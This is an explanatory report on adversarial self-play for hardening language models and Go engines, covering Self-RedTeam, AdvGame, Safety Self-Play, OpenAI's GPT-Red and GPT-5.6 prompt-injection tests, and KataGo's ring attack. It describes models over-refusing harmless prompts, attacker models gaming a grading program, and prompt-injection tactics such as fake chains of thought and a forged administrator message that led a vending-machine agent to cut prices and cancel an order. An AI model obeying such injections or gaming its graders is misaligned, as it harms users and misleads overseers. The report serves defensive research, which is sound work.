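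Needless refusals were hard to avoid with Llama 3.1 8B, even with harmless seeds. After self-play without private reasoning, the model answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, down from 98.4%. Adding private reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding the everyday examples as well raised it to 93.6%.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the latent method gave a lower ASR on WildJailbreak, 13.8% compared with 19.2% for self-play. But on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, the share of harmless questions it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, while the self-play model answered 94.8%. The latent-trained model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so XSTest's wording may partly explain the drop.

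### Overfitting to the judge

A defender trained on a judge's labels may learn what the judge accepts instead of learning to be safe. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training Qwen2.5-7B with one judge, Qwen3Guard, and scoring it with another, WildGuard. The ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% when they trained with WildGuard itself. Self-play also lowered the ASR on PAIR and X-Teaming, which other judges scored. They claim improvements on all four test sets that were scored without a guard model, but on one of these, StrongREJECT, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

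An outside check supports most of the gains. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B model that Liu and colleagues had released. Their judge was GPT-4o, instructed to look for harmful content and not just the absence of a refusal. They found that self-play had lowered the ASR from 69.6% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak and from 31.6% to 16.8% on HarmBench. On DAN, the ASR was 36.3% both before and after self-play, but Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The gains on WildJailbreak and HarmBench therefore don't depend on WildGuard, but the gain on DAN seems to depend on how the replies are scored.

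Another possible response is to train the judge along with the players. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds the judge as a third role, which learns to distinguish unsafe replies, simple refusals and useful guidance, and reports safety gains of 10% to 30% for the defender. Because the judge changes during training, measuring such gains requires a separate, fixed standard.

### Rewards that do not sum to zero

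Self-RedTeam's main rewards are zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because any failure by the defender counts as a success for the attacker, even if the defender was only confused into producing gibberish. The attacker then learns to cause confusion, and the defender gets little practice against prompts that draw out harmful answers. The problem is probably milder under Self-RedTeam's rewards. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would most likely count as a safe answer that doesn't refuse, which gives the attacker 0 instead of −2.

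AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting the opposite response from the one the defender should give, instead of simply reversing the defender's reward. When the seed is harmful, the judge rewards the defender for deflecting the request towards safe, related information and the attacker for getting compliance. When the seed is harmless, the judge rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for causing a deflection. The attacker gains nothing by making the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection. It has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

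AdvGame also has the judge compare replies instead of scoring them one at a time, because language models are poor at scoring a single reply consistently but better at choosing between two. In each round, the attacker writes two prompts from the same seed, and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two winning replies to decide which prompt was the better attack. A prompt that has lost the seed's meaning always loses to one that has kept it. The update makes the preferred prompt and replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The prompts and replies are generated using a running average of each model's recent weights, which is steadier than its newest version.

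Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the design one at a time. The figures are attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
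| AdvGame, no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to self-play. Its attacker learned only to write in the correct format, but still produced new rewrites for the defender to practise on. Letting the attacker improve roughly halved the ASR on WildJailbreak and made almost no difference on HarmBench. The type of judge and the running average mattered much more. So a learning attacker helps, but much of what AdvGame achieves comes from making reinforcement learning stable and giving it a reliable reward. No row restores only the zero-sum reward, so the table doesn't show how much the swapped goals contribute.

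AdvGame also reduced the share of suspicious-looking harmless prompts that the models answered, from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Paulus and colleagues trained only against attacks in readable language. When they ran PAIR against the Qwen models, the attack success rate was 37.2% for Self-RedTeam and 7.2% for AdvGame. Under GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build unreadable strings, AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam, at 25.3% against 23.4%.

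### Shared or separate weights

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model as both attacker and defender. One model needs about half the memory of two, and a model that attacks itself may expose its own blind spots instead of learning the habits of an outside attacker.

Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker. A model that becomes better at refusing harmful requests may start refusing to write attacks. In a sample of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs as the attacker, 25.3% were refusals, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's general tendency to refuse, and note that its defence still improved.

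Paulus and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a model is unsafe to deploy as the defender if the right instructions can make it write harmful attacks. Liu and colleagues accept that their trained models need extra protection and recommend filters and controlled access. AdvGame avoids the problem by training two models and keeping only one as the defender. For Llama, its attacker starts from a copy without safety training because the ordinary version refuses to write attacks. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that uncensored models don't automatically make good attackers and need training against the defender's particular weaknesses.

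Experiments have given conflicting results on whether separating the attacker and defender helps. Paulus and colleagues built a version of AdvGame that uses single scores, as Self-RedTeam does, and a similar form of reinforcement learning, but keeps separate models and swapped goals. It lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak to 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. However, the two systems differ in both weights and rewards, and they used different judges. AdvGame also had far more computing power available, up to 48 hours on 16 processors, compared with two to four hours on four processors.

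Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. Their system, Safety Self-Play, normally uses one model for both roles. When they split it into two models that still trained against each other, the average ASR across six attacks on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.0% to 6.2%, and the result for Llama 3 8B was similar. This is the more direct test, because it changes only whether the two roles share weights. But its evidence for sharing weights is suggestive at best. Both figures are far below the undefended model's 77.7%, and the researchers used the same scoring scheme to set rewards in training and to count successful attacks in testing. They also report two different results, 5.1% and 10.1%, for what appears to be the same model under the same attack.

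A third arrangement keeps one model but separates what each role learns. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue that when both roles update the same weights, they become consistent with each other and the attacks stop putting pressure on the defender. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. Each role's rewards change only its own adapter, so developers can leave the attacker's adapter out of the model they release.

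*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends the method to attacks spread over several turns. For Qwen, the adapters contain 30 to 70 million weights in total, or roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the model, so separating the roles takes little extra memory. The paper tests the trained attacker against the original defender and the original attacker against the trained defender. Its judge also has a third verdict, "defanged", for attempts that fail because the attacker has made them harmless, since a defender could otherwise get credit for resisting them.

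### Replaying past failures

In ordinary self-play, the defender trains only on what the current attacker produces. If the attacker stops using a tactic, the defender may gradually lose its resistance to that tactic, and the attacker can later bring it back. The two players can repeat this cycle without either improving.

Safety Self-Play counters this by storing failures and returning to them. A judge scores each reply from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The scores convert into rewards that always add up to 1:

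$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}$$

If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the prompt that beat it goes into a pool. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the harmful goal that it failed to achieve goes into a second pool. To choose which cases to replay, the system computes a priority for each one:

$$(1 - \bar r) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

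$\bar r$ is the latest reward on that case, $N$ is the number of cases in the pool, and $n$ is how often the system has already replayed this one. The first term is larger for cases that the model still handles badly, and the second is larger for cases that the system has seldom replayed. In a pool of 80, a complete failure replayed nine times has a priority of about 1.9. A milder failure, with a reward of 0.25 and no replays, has a priority of about 3.7, so the system replays it first. A case leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5.

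A reply with a score of 3 gives the defender exactly 0.5, which meets that threshold and is enough to keep the case out of the pool or remove it. In testing, however, Wang, Wang and colleagues count any score of 3 or more as a successful attack. The system can therefore treat a weakness as solved even though the same reply would count as a failure in the final evaluation.

Even so, replay lowered the ASR in the experiments. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average ASR across the six attacks was 5.1% without replay and 2.0% with the full system. Choosing old cases at random instead of by priority gave 4.2%. The benefit was smaller on Mistral3-8B, where the average was 6.5% without replay and 5.3% with it. On that model, random choice did slightly better than the priority formula on three of the six attacks.

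The reward curves are consistent with the idea that replay stops the attacker and defender from cycling. Without a replay pool, their rewards oscillate around 0.5, one rising as the other falls, but with a pool both drift upwards. The two rewards from any single exchange still add up to 1, so the joint rise presumably comes from old cases that each role replays and learns to handle.

Unlike Self-RedTeam, which includes harmless seeds, Safety Self-Play uses only harmful training goals, 5,000 in total, so its rewards do not discourage a defender from refusing everything. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 25.3% of the safe queries on OR-Bench, another test of excessive refusal. Four other defences refused more, between 29.6% and 36.2%. The paper gives no rate for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the 25.3% the training added.

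## What do the metrics and improvement curves of self-play show?

The easiest curve to plot from a self-play run is the training attack success rate (ASR), the share of the current attacker's attempts that succeed against the current defender. Both models change between points, so each point shows only how the two compare at that moment. A flat curve may mean that both improved equally or that neither improved.

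A simple model shows why. Give the attacker a skill $a$ and the defender a skill $d$, and let each attack succeed with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

With $a=0$ and $d=1$, the ASR is 27%. If each side then gains 3 points of skill, the difference between them doesn't change, so the training ASR stays at 27%. The improvement is visible only when models from different stages of training are tested against each other.

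| | Early defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 27% | 2% |
| Late attacker | 88% | 27% |

Training ASR records only the diagonal from top left to bottom right. If neither model had learned anything, all four entries would be 27%. A cross-play table extends this comparison to every pairing of attacker and defender checkpoints (saved versions).

### A defender that forgets

The model above gives each side a single skill, so a defender that improves against one attacker improves against all of them. Real attacks come in different types, and a defender can get better at stopping one type while getting worse at stopping another.

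Suppose an attacker can use three types of attack: a fictional story (A), a forged notice from an administrator (B) and a request hidden in character codes (C). The untrained defender blocks 10% of each. In round 1 the attacker uses A, and training cuts its success rate from 90% to 5%. The attacker switches to B in round 2 and to C in round 3, with the same result each time. But after each round, the defender blocks 95% of the type it was just trained against and only 10% of the other two.

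| ASR against | Type A | Type B | Type C | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1, trained on A | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Generation 2, trained on B | 90% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Generation 3, trained on C | 90% | 90% | 5% | 90% |

In the training log, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 90% to 5% three times, so every round looks like progress. But an attacker that can choose its type still succeeds 90% of the time against every generation, the same rate as before training. Averaging over the three types hides part of the problem, because the average is 62% for each generation, which looks like a real improvement on the original 90%.

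If the defender instead kept what it learned, so that generation 3 blocked 95% of all three attack types, the training log would look the same, but the attacker's best choice would succeed only 5% of the time. To tell the two defenders apart, a tester has to run the attacks from rounds 1 and 2 against generation 3. Safety Self-Play replays past failures to train a defender that keeps what it learns.

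A full cross-play table would reveal a defender that has forgotten how to stop earlier attacks, but it covers only attackers from the training run. If those attackers never tried a type of attack, the table can't show how well it would work. A held-out attacker might find that type, but only if it can adapt to the defence instead of just replaying old attacks.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest documented training run devoted to language model safety. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI uses internally, mainly to find prompt injections that work against its own GPT models.

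Under its threat model, GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files while the defender carries out an ordinary task. It could replace a single search result, for example, but not the file in which a user gives the agent standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to alter. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it then sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probability of each token, which is more feedback than most outside attackers would get.

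Each round of training begins with a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal for it, such as sending simulated private data to an outside server or deleting a directory. GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft until it accepts the draft or runs out of time. The system discards these trial runs and checks the final attack with a mix of programs and language models. An attack that violates the threat model receives no reward. Otherwise, the system inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue.

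GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, which discourages blanket refusal. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a population of models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series.

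Wallace and colleagues used many defenders because attackers trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. To check that using many helps, they trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that many were specific to their targets. Testing transfer is a better way to measure diversity than counting differently worded prompts, which may all exploit the same weakness.

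### The training curves

The published curves come from smaller experiments, not from GPT-Red's own run. The attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model. They played on IH-Challenge, a set of tasks in which the defender must follow a developer's rule, such as never revealing a PIN, despite a user message designed to make it break the rule. OpenAI calls this a direct prompt injection, as opposed to an indirect one, which arrives in content that the agent reads.

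Training ASR rose and fell repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues interpret each fall as the defender learning to resist a tactic, and each rise as the attacker finding another. Crude attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later, including the "fake chain of thought", in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats it as its own conclusion. Their interpretation is plausible, but the forgetful defender in the example would also produce such a curve.

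The defender's scores on held-out tests of direct prompt injection are better evidence. They rose almost steadily during self-play, whereas the average score of a defender that kept forgetting what it had learned would have stopped improving after the first round. Self-play also improved the defender faster and led to a better final score than training against attackers that never learned, even when those attackers could query the defender and revise their attacks.

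In the checkpoint comparison, later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills while gaining new ones. The comparison is less informative about whether the defender forgot old skills, because the evidence for that is how late defenders handle early attackers, and the early attackers here were too weak to test them much.

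A worse attacker can even have a high training ASR. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker did well against that defender but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat one tactic. Attackers also raised their scores by exploiting the grading program. In one task, the developer's rules banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program marked the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that such tricks were common.

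An ASR also depends on how many queries the attacker may make. In another experiment, an attacker that does not learn had a fixed number of queries. It succeeded more often when it could study each reply before trying again than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The experiment counted a case as broken if any attempt succeeded. Under that definition, extra attempts can raise the ASR but not lower it, so two published rates are comparable only if the attackers were allowed the same number of queries.

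### GPT-Red and human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models and succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

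Part of that lead comes from being able to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better once it could query the defender and revise. GPT-Red did better still, which suggests that its training also helped.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. The comparison could not measure this ability because its scenarios and goals were set in advance.

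GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single system, but the attack worked even though GPT-Red had only a description and a simulation to prepare with.

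### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, and tested the new model in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios | New ones by GPT-Red, which could query GPT-5.6 | Over 96% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | Prompt injections unlike those in training | Just over 50% to 89% |
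| Competition scenarios | The original human attacks, replayed | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Direct prompt injection | GPT-Red's | 99.95% |
| Direct prompt injection | A collection of fake chains of thought | 95.9% |

GPT-Red's ASR in the first row, below 4%, can't be compared directly with the 84% it achieved against GPT-5.1, because the first is an average over attempts and the second is the share of scenarios in which it succeeded. An attacker that succeeds in 4% of its attempts can break many more than 4% of scenarios if it can keep trying. The trend is still clear, because Wallace and colleagues also measured earlier models, back to GPT-5.3, by the average over attempts, and the ASR fell with each release.

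The two rows on direct prompt injection show how much an ASR depends on the mix of attacks. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but on 4.1% of the fake chains of thought, about 80 times as often. The 4.1% was still a large improvement on GPT-5.1, which failed on 94.8% of the fake chains of thought.

The held-out tests in the second row are the most demanding. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and the whole domain of agentic coding, where an agent edits and runs software. A model that had only memorised its training attacks would probably have done badly on these tests. GPT-5.6's failure rate still ranged from 11% to almost 50%, although Wallace and colleagues warn that errors and ambiguities in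 the grading sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

A more serious limitation is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the test. If GPT-Red never produces some type of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against that type, and GPT-Red's part of the test doesn't include it either. GPT-Red could adjust its attempts to GPT-5.6's replies, but it had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed, so it had not been trained to exploit that model's weaknesses. Further training against GPT-5.6 could make GPT-Red more successful, as happened with the adversary in Go.

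The human attacks avoid this dependence on GPT-Red, but nobody rewrote them for GPT-5.6, so they form a static attack set. Such sets are now largely too easy for strong models. An August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the model's system card (a developer's report on its safety tests), gives the new model a score of 1.000 on known prompt injections delivered through connected services. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored 1.000, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.998. Because all three models score almost perfectly, the test can still reveal a large drop in robustness but can no longer show which model is the most robust.

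A defender can also lower its ASR by becoming less capable or refusing too much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary capabilities and showed no sign of excessive refusal in tests for it. The announcement gives no scores for these tests, so readers can't compare the gain in robustness with any loss of usefulness, which they can do for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

### A test by a competitor

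OpenAI ran all of those tests itself. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's comparison of its own models with its competitors' on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The table lists these results beside OpenAI's own early August figures for the three versions of GPT-5.6, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's figures are reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

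| ASR for indirect prompt injection | OpenAI's test, per attempt | Anthropic's test, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Anthropic's attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt, close to OpenAI's figure. The success rate rose to 20.0% within 15 attempts, so the per-attempt rate is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

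The two tests' results differ in almost every other respect. Luna was the most robust of the three versions in OpenAI's test and the least robust, by a wide margin, in Anthropic's. The different numbers of attempts may explain part of this, but a complete reversal suggests that the two sets of attacks exploit different weaknesses. Sol also did barely better than GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's test, but Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 improved on earlier models in every evaluation they ran.

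One explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular and gained much less against others. But the comparison with GPT-5.5 measures only what the latest round of self-play added, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, and its own Claude Opus 5 came first, with an ASR of 2.0% within 15 attempts, so the gap between Claude and GPT models calls for caution. Anthropic's interest is less likely to explain the similar scores of the two OpenAI models. Those scores are therefore evidence against a large general improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, but they come from one benchmark, and a test by an organisation that doesn't sell models would carry more weight.

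### Hardening software instead of weights

Self-play can also improve a defence without changing any model's weights. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a red-team agent attacks a system and a blue-team agent repairs it. The agents start each round afresh, so any progress is stored in the repaired software.

The first experiment used a web application for managing a pharmacy, with ten known vulnerabilities. The red agent attacked the application and wrote a report on each weakness it exploited. The blue agent used the reports to find the faulty code, rewrote it and restarted the application. The agents repeated this for five rounds.

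An attack on software can fail simply because the repair has broken the application, so Huang and colleagues use three measures:

- the fake defence success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack fails, whether or not the application still works;
- the true defence success rate, the share in which the attack fails and the application still works;
- the service disruption rate, which is the difference between them.

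If attacks fail in nine out of ten cases but the application is broken in six of those nine, the fake rate is 90%, the true rate is 30% and the disruption rate is 60%. The measure of security therefore also checks ordinary performance, which developers of language models have to report separately as a refusal rate.

The true rate reached 80% in round 3 and 90% in round 5, with no disruption in any round. Disruption peaked at 60% in a comparison system whose agents cooperated on repairs without a red team. Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of disruption to the red team's precise reports, which gave the blue agent less reason to make sweeping changes. The test covered only ten vulnerabilities in one application, so a true rate of 90% means nine cases. They acknowledge that the method needs larger and more varied tests.

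They also report that the number of successful exploits rose from five to seven, and take this as a sign that the red team was improving. But the count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and a red team whose skill never changed could also have found two new exploits in later rounds.

The second experiment was closer to the other systems in this section. The blue team maintained written rules for a filter protecting a chatbot, and the red team looked for jailbreaks that got past it. After each round, a language model studied the successful jailbreaks and added more general rules. Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests that the filter stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts per successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.09. That average leaves out the requests on which the red team never succeeded, so it understates how much harder jailbreaking became.

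Huang and colleagues also replayed each round's successful jailbreaks against later versions of the filter, which is one half of a cross-play table. Later versions did better against the jailbreaks from every round, so the filter did not forget. Forgetting is less likely here than in a trained model because the blue team added rules without discarding the old ones. The filter blocked very few harmless requests, but the blue team had used those requests to check its new rules, so the false-positive rate could be higher on others.

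On JailbreakBench, a static public collection of attacks that was not used in the game, the filter's success rate rose from 96% with the starting rules to 99% with the final ones. Yet the starting rules had stopped none of the red team's attacks in the first round. In the fourth round, the red team still succeeded on 55% of its requests against the rules from round 3. The final rules were not tested against a new round of attacks.

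## Does a defence that emerges from self-play withstand a new attacker?

After self-play, a new attacker can study the finished defender at leisure and may use methods that were absent from its training. Experiments in Go suggest that such an attacker can succeed, although game theory gives a reason to hope that it will fail.

### A theorem about the ideal end point

Liu and colleagues justify Self-RedTeam with a theorem about a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge scores the exchange between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores −1 and any safe reply, including a refusal, scores 0 or more. The defender's objective is to maximise the average score, and the attacker's is to minimise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, a defender at such an equilibrium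 replies safely to every possible prompt, including those its attacker never sends.

At an equilibrium, no prompt draws a harmful reply from the defender. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against any attacker, so the equilibrium defender must also average at least 0, or it would gain by refusing everything. If some prompt drew a harmful reply, an attacker could push the defender's average down to −1 by sending only that prompt. The current attacker would then gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

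In symbols, let $V(A,D)$ be the average score when attacker $A$ meets defender $D$, let $R$ be the defender that refuses everything, and let $r(x,D)$ be the average score on prompt $x$. At an equilibrium $(A^*,D^*)$,

$$r(x,D^*) \;\ge\; V(A^*,D^*) \;\ge\; V(A^*,R) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The first step holds because the attacker can't gain by always sending $x$, and the second because the defender can't gain by always refusing.

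The proof assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, but language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get both safe and harmful ones. The inequality then limits only the average score. If the best safe replies score 1, a prompt that gets a harmful reply half the time can still average 0.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes an equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee training will reach one. Their model also plays both attacker and defender with one set of weights, so an update to one role changes the other, whereas the definition of equilibrium lets each player change strategy while the other's stays fixed.

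The self-play attacker must be able to send any prompt, but in practice it sends what a language model writes when told to disguise a request. It is unlikely to produce unreadable strings like those GCG builds, and the game doesn't allow attacks spread over several turns.

A reply counts as "safe" if the judge rates it safe. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harmful reply, a defender at a perfect equilibrium can give that kind of reply every time.

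The theorem also requires the rewards to sum to zero, so it doesn't apply to AdvGame, whose rewards do not. Self-RedTeam's main rewards sum to zero, but it adds others for correct formatting and for keeping the intent of the seed prompt. Liu and colleagues treat these additions as limits on the strategies each side may use, and argue that the theorem then holds unchanged. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which undercuts the proof because it relies on the defender being free to refuse everything. A repaired proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that never confuses harmful prompts with harmless ones, and it is far from clear that a real network can be trained to do that.

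The requirement of an exact equilibrium is easier to relax. Suppose that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. Each of the first two steps in the inequality can then fail by at most $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$r(x,D) \;\ge\; V(A,D)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; V(A,R)-2\varepsilon \;\ge\; -2\varepsilon .$$

No prompt scores below $-2\varepsilon$ on average. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and safe replies score 0, no prompt can draw a harmful reply more than 10% of the time. An attacker who made 15 independent tries with a prompt at that 10% limit would still have a 79% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

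Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, the largest gain available from any strategy. The theorem requires an upper bound on it, but search can give only a lower bound. If a defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a single unsafe prompt makes $\varepsilon$ at least 0.5. Showing that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 would therefore mean ruling out every unsafe prompt, which is the conclusion the theorem was meant to supply.

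During training, the defender's rate of harmless replies settles near 100% against its own attacker, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that training is approaching the equilibrium. They also tested the defender against two automated attacks that played no part in training: PAIR, and AutoDAN, which optimises the wording of a prompt. Self-play reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 30.5% to 18.5%, and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. Both attacks deliver a single prompt, so the theorem's game includes them, and at an exact equilibrium both would fail every time. A different judge scored these tests, which may explain some of the successes, but probably not a success rate as high as AutoDAN's.

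### Training a new attacker against a frozen defender

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned the search for a better attacker into a standard measurement. The tester freezes the defender, which makes it part of the attacker's environment and reduces the game to a single-player problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a strategy that beats the defender. The strategy it finds is an approximate best response, and the amount by which its score exceeds the attacker's score when both sides play perfectly is a lower bound on the defender's exploitability.

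Timbers and colleagues measured how much the method misses by testing it on games small enough for a computer to calculate a player's exploitability exactly, meaning the amount a perfect opponent would win against it. Against a learned player, the new attacker found 93% of this amount in a miniature form of poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. In a larger poker game, it found only 69% against a player that always calls, which is about as simple as an opponent can be.

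In chess, the new attacker beat a program saved early in its training but failed against every later version. The later versions still had weaknesses, since even the finished program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above its fifth difficulty level. Timbers and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of learning signal, because an attacker that starts from random play and never wins has no successes to learn from. An attacker's failure may therefore reflect this lack of signal rather than a robust defence.

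Testing a learned defence against a strong all-round opponent is not enough, because an opponent that specialises in beating that defence can do more damage. In the miniature poker game, a nearly perfect player won only 30% of the most that could be won from the same learned player. The nearly perfect player had learned to avoid losing, and a player who plays safely does not fully exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

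Exploitability is also an imperfect measure of strength. A chess player who loses only to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one who always resigns, because the best opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training the attacker needed.

### Three attempts to harden KataGo

Wang and colleagues used the same general approach against KataGo. They had reason to expect difficulty, because self-play should already have exposed any weakness that is easy to find. Their attacker began with random weights, so they trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more positions per move.

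The attacker leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring and captures it, and KataGo fails to detect the danger until too late. The attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats people, but even amateurs beat the attacker, which makes the ranking circular. Some researchers had argued that such circles become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go, in which case self-play would have little trouble with them.

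Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defender examines per move, and "compute" is the total computation used to train the attacker, as a share of that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before hardening | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
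| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

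KataGo's developer had already added the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions modelled on the attack. Most of the new attackers that beat the resulting networks used variants of the ring attack, but the "gift" attacker instead gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from capturing back. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the gift attack and of a newer ring attack to the training. Three months later, Tseng and colleagues could still train an attacker that beat KataGo in most games at a very high level of search.

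The second defence comes closest to the self-play systems used for language models. Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

Every attacker then played every defender. With a modest amount of search, the final defender beat all eight attackers it had trained to resist, so unlike the defender in the three-generation example, it had kept its earlier defences. But the ninth attacker, trained after the defender was finished, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The cross-play table alone would have made the defender look close to secure.

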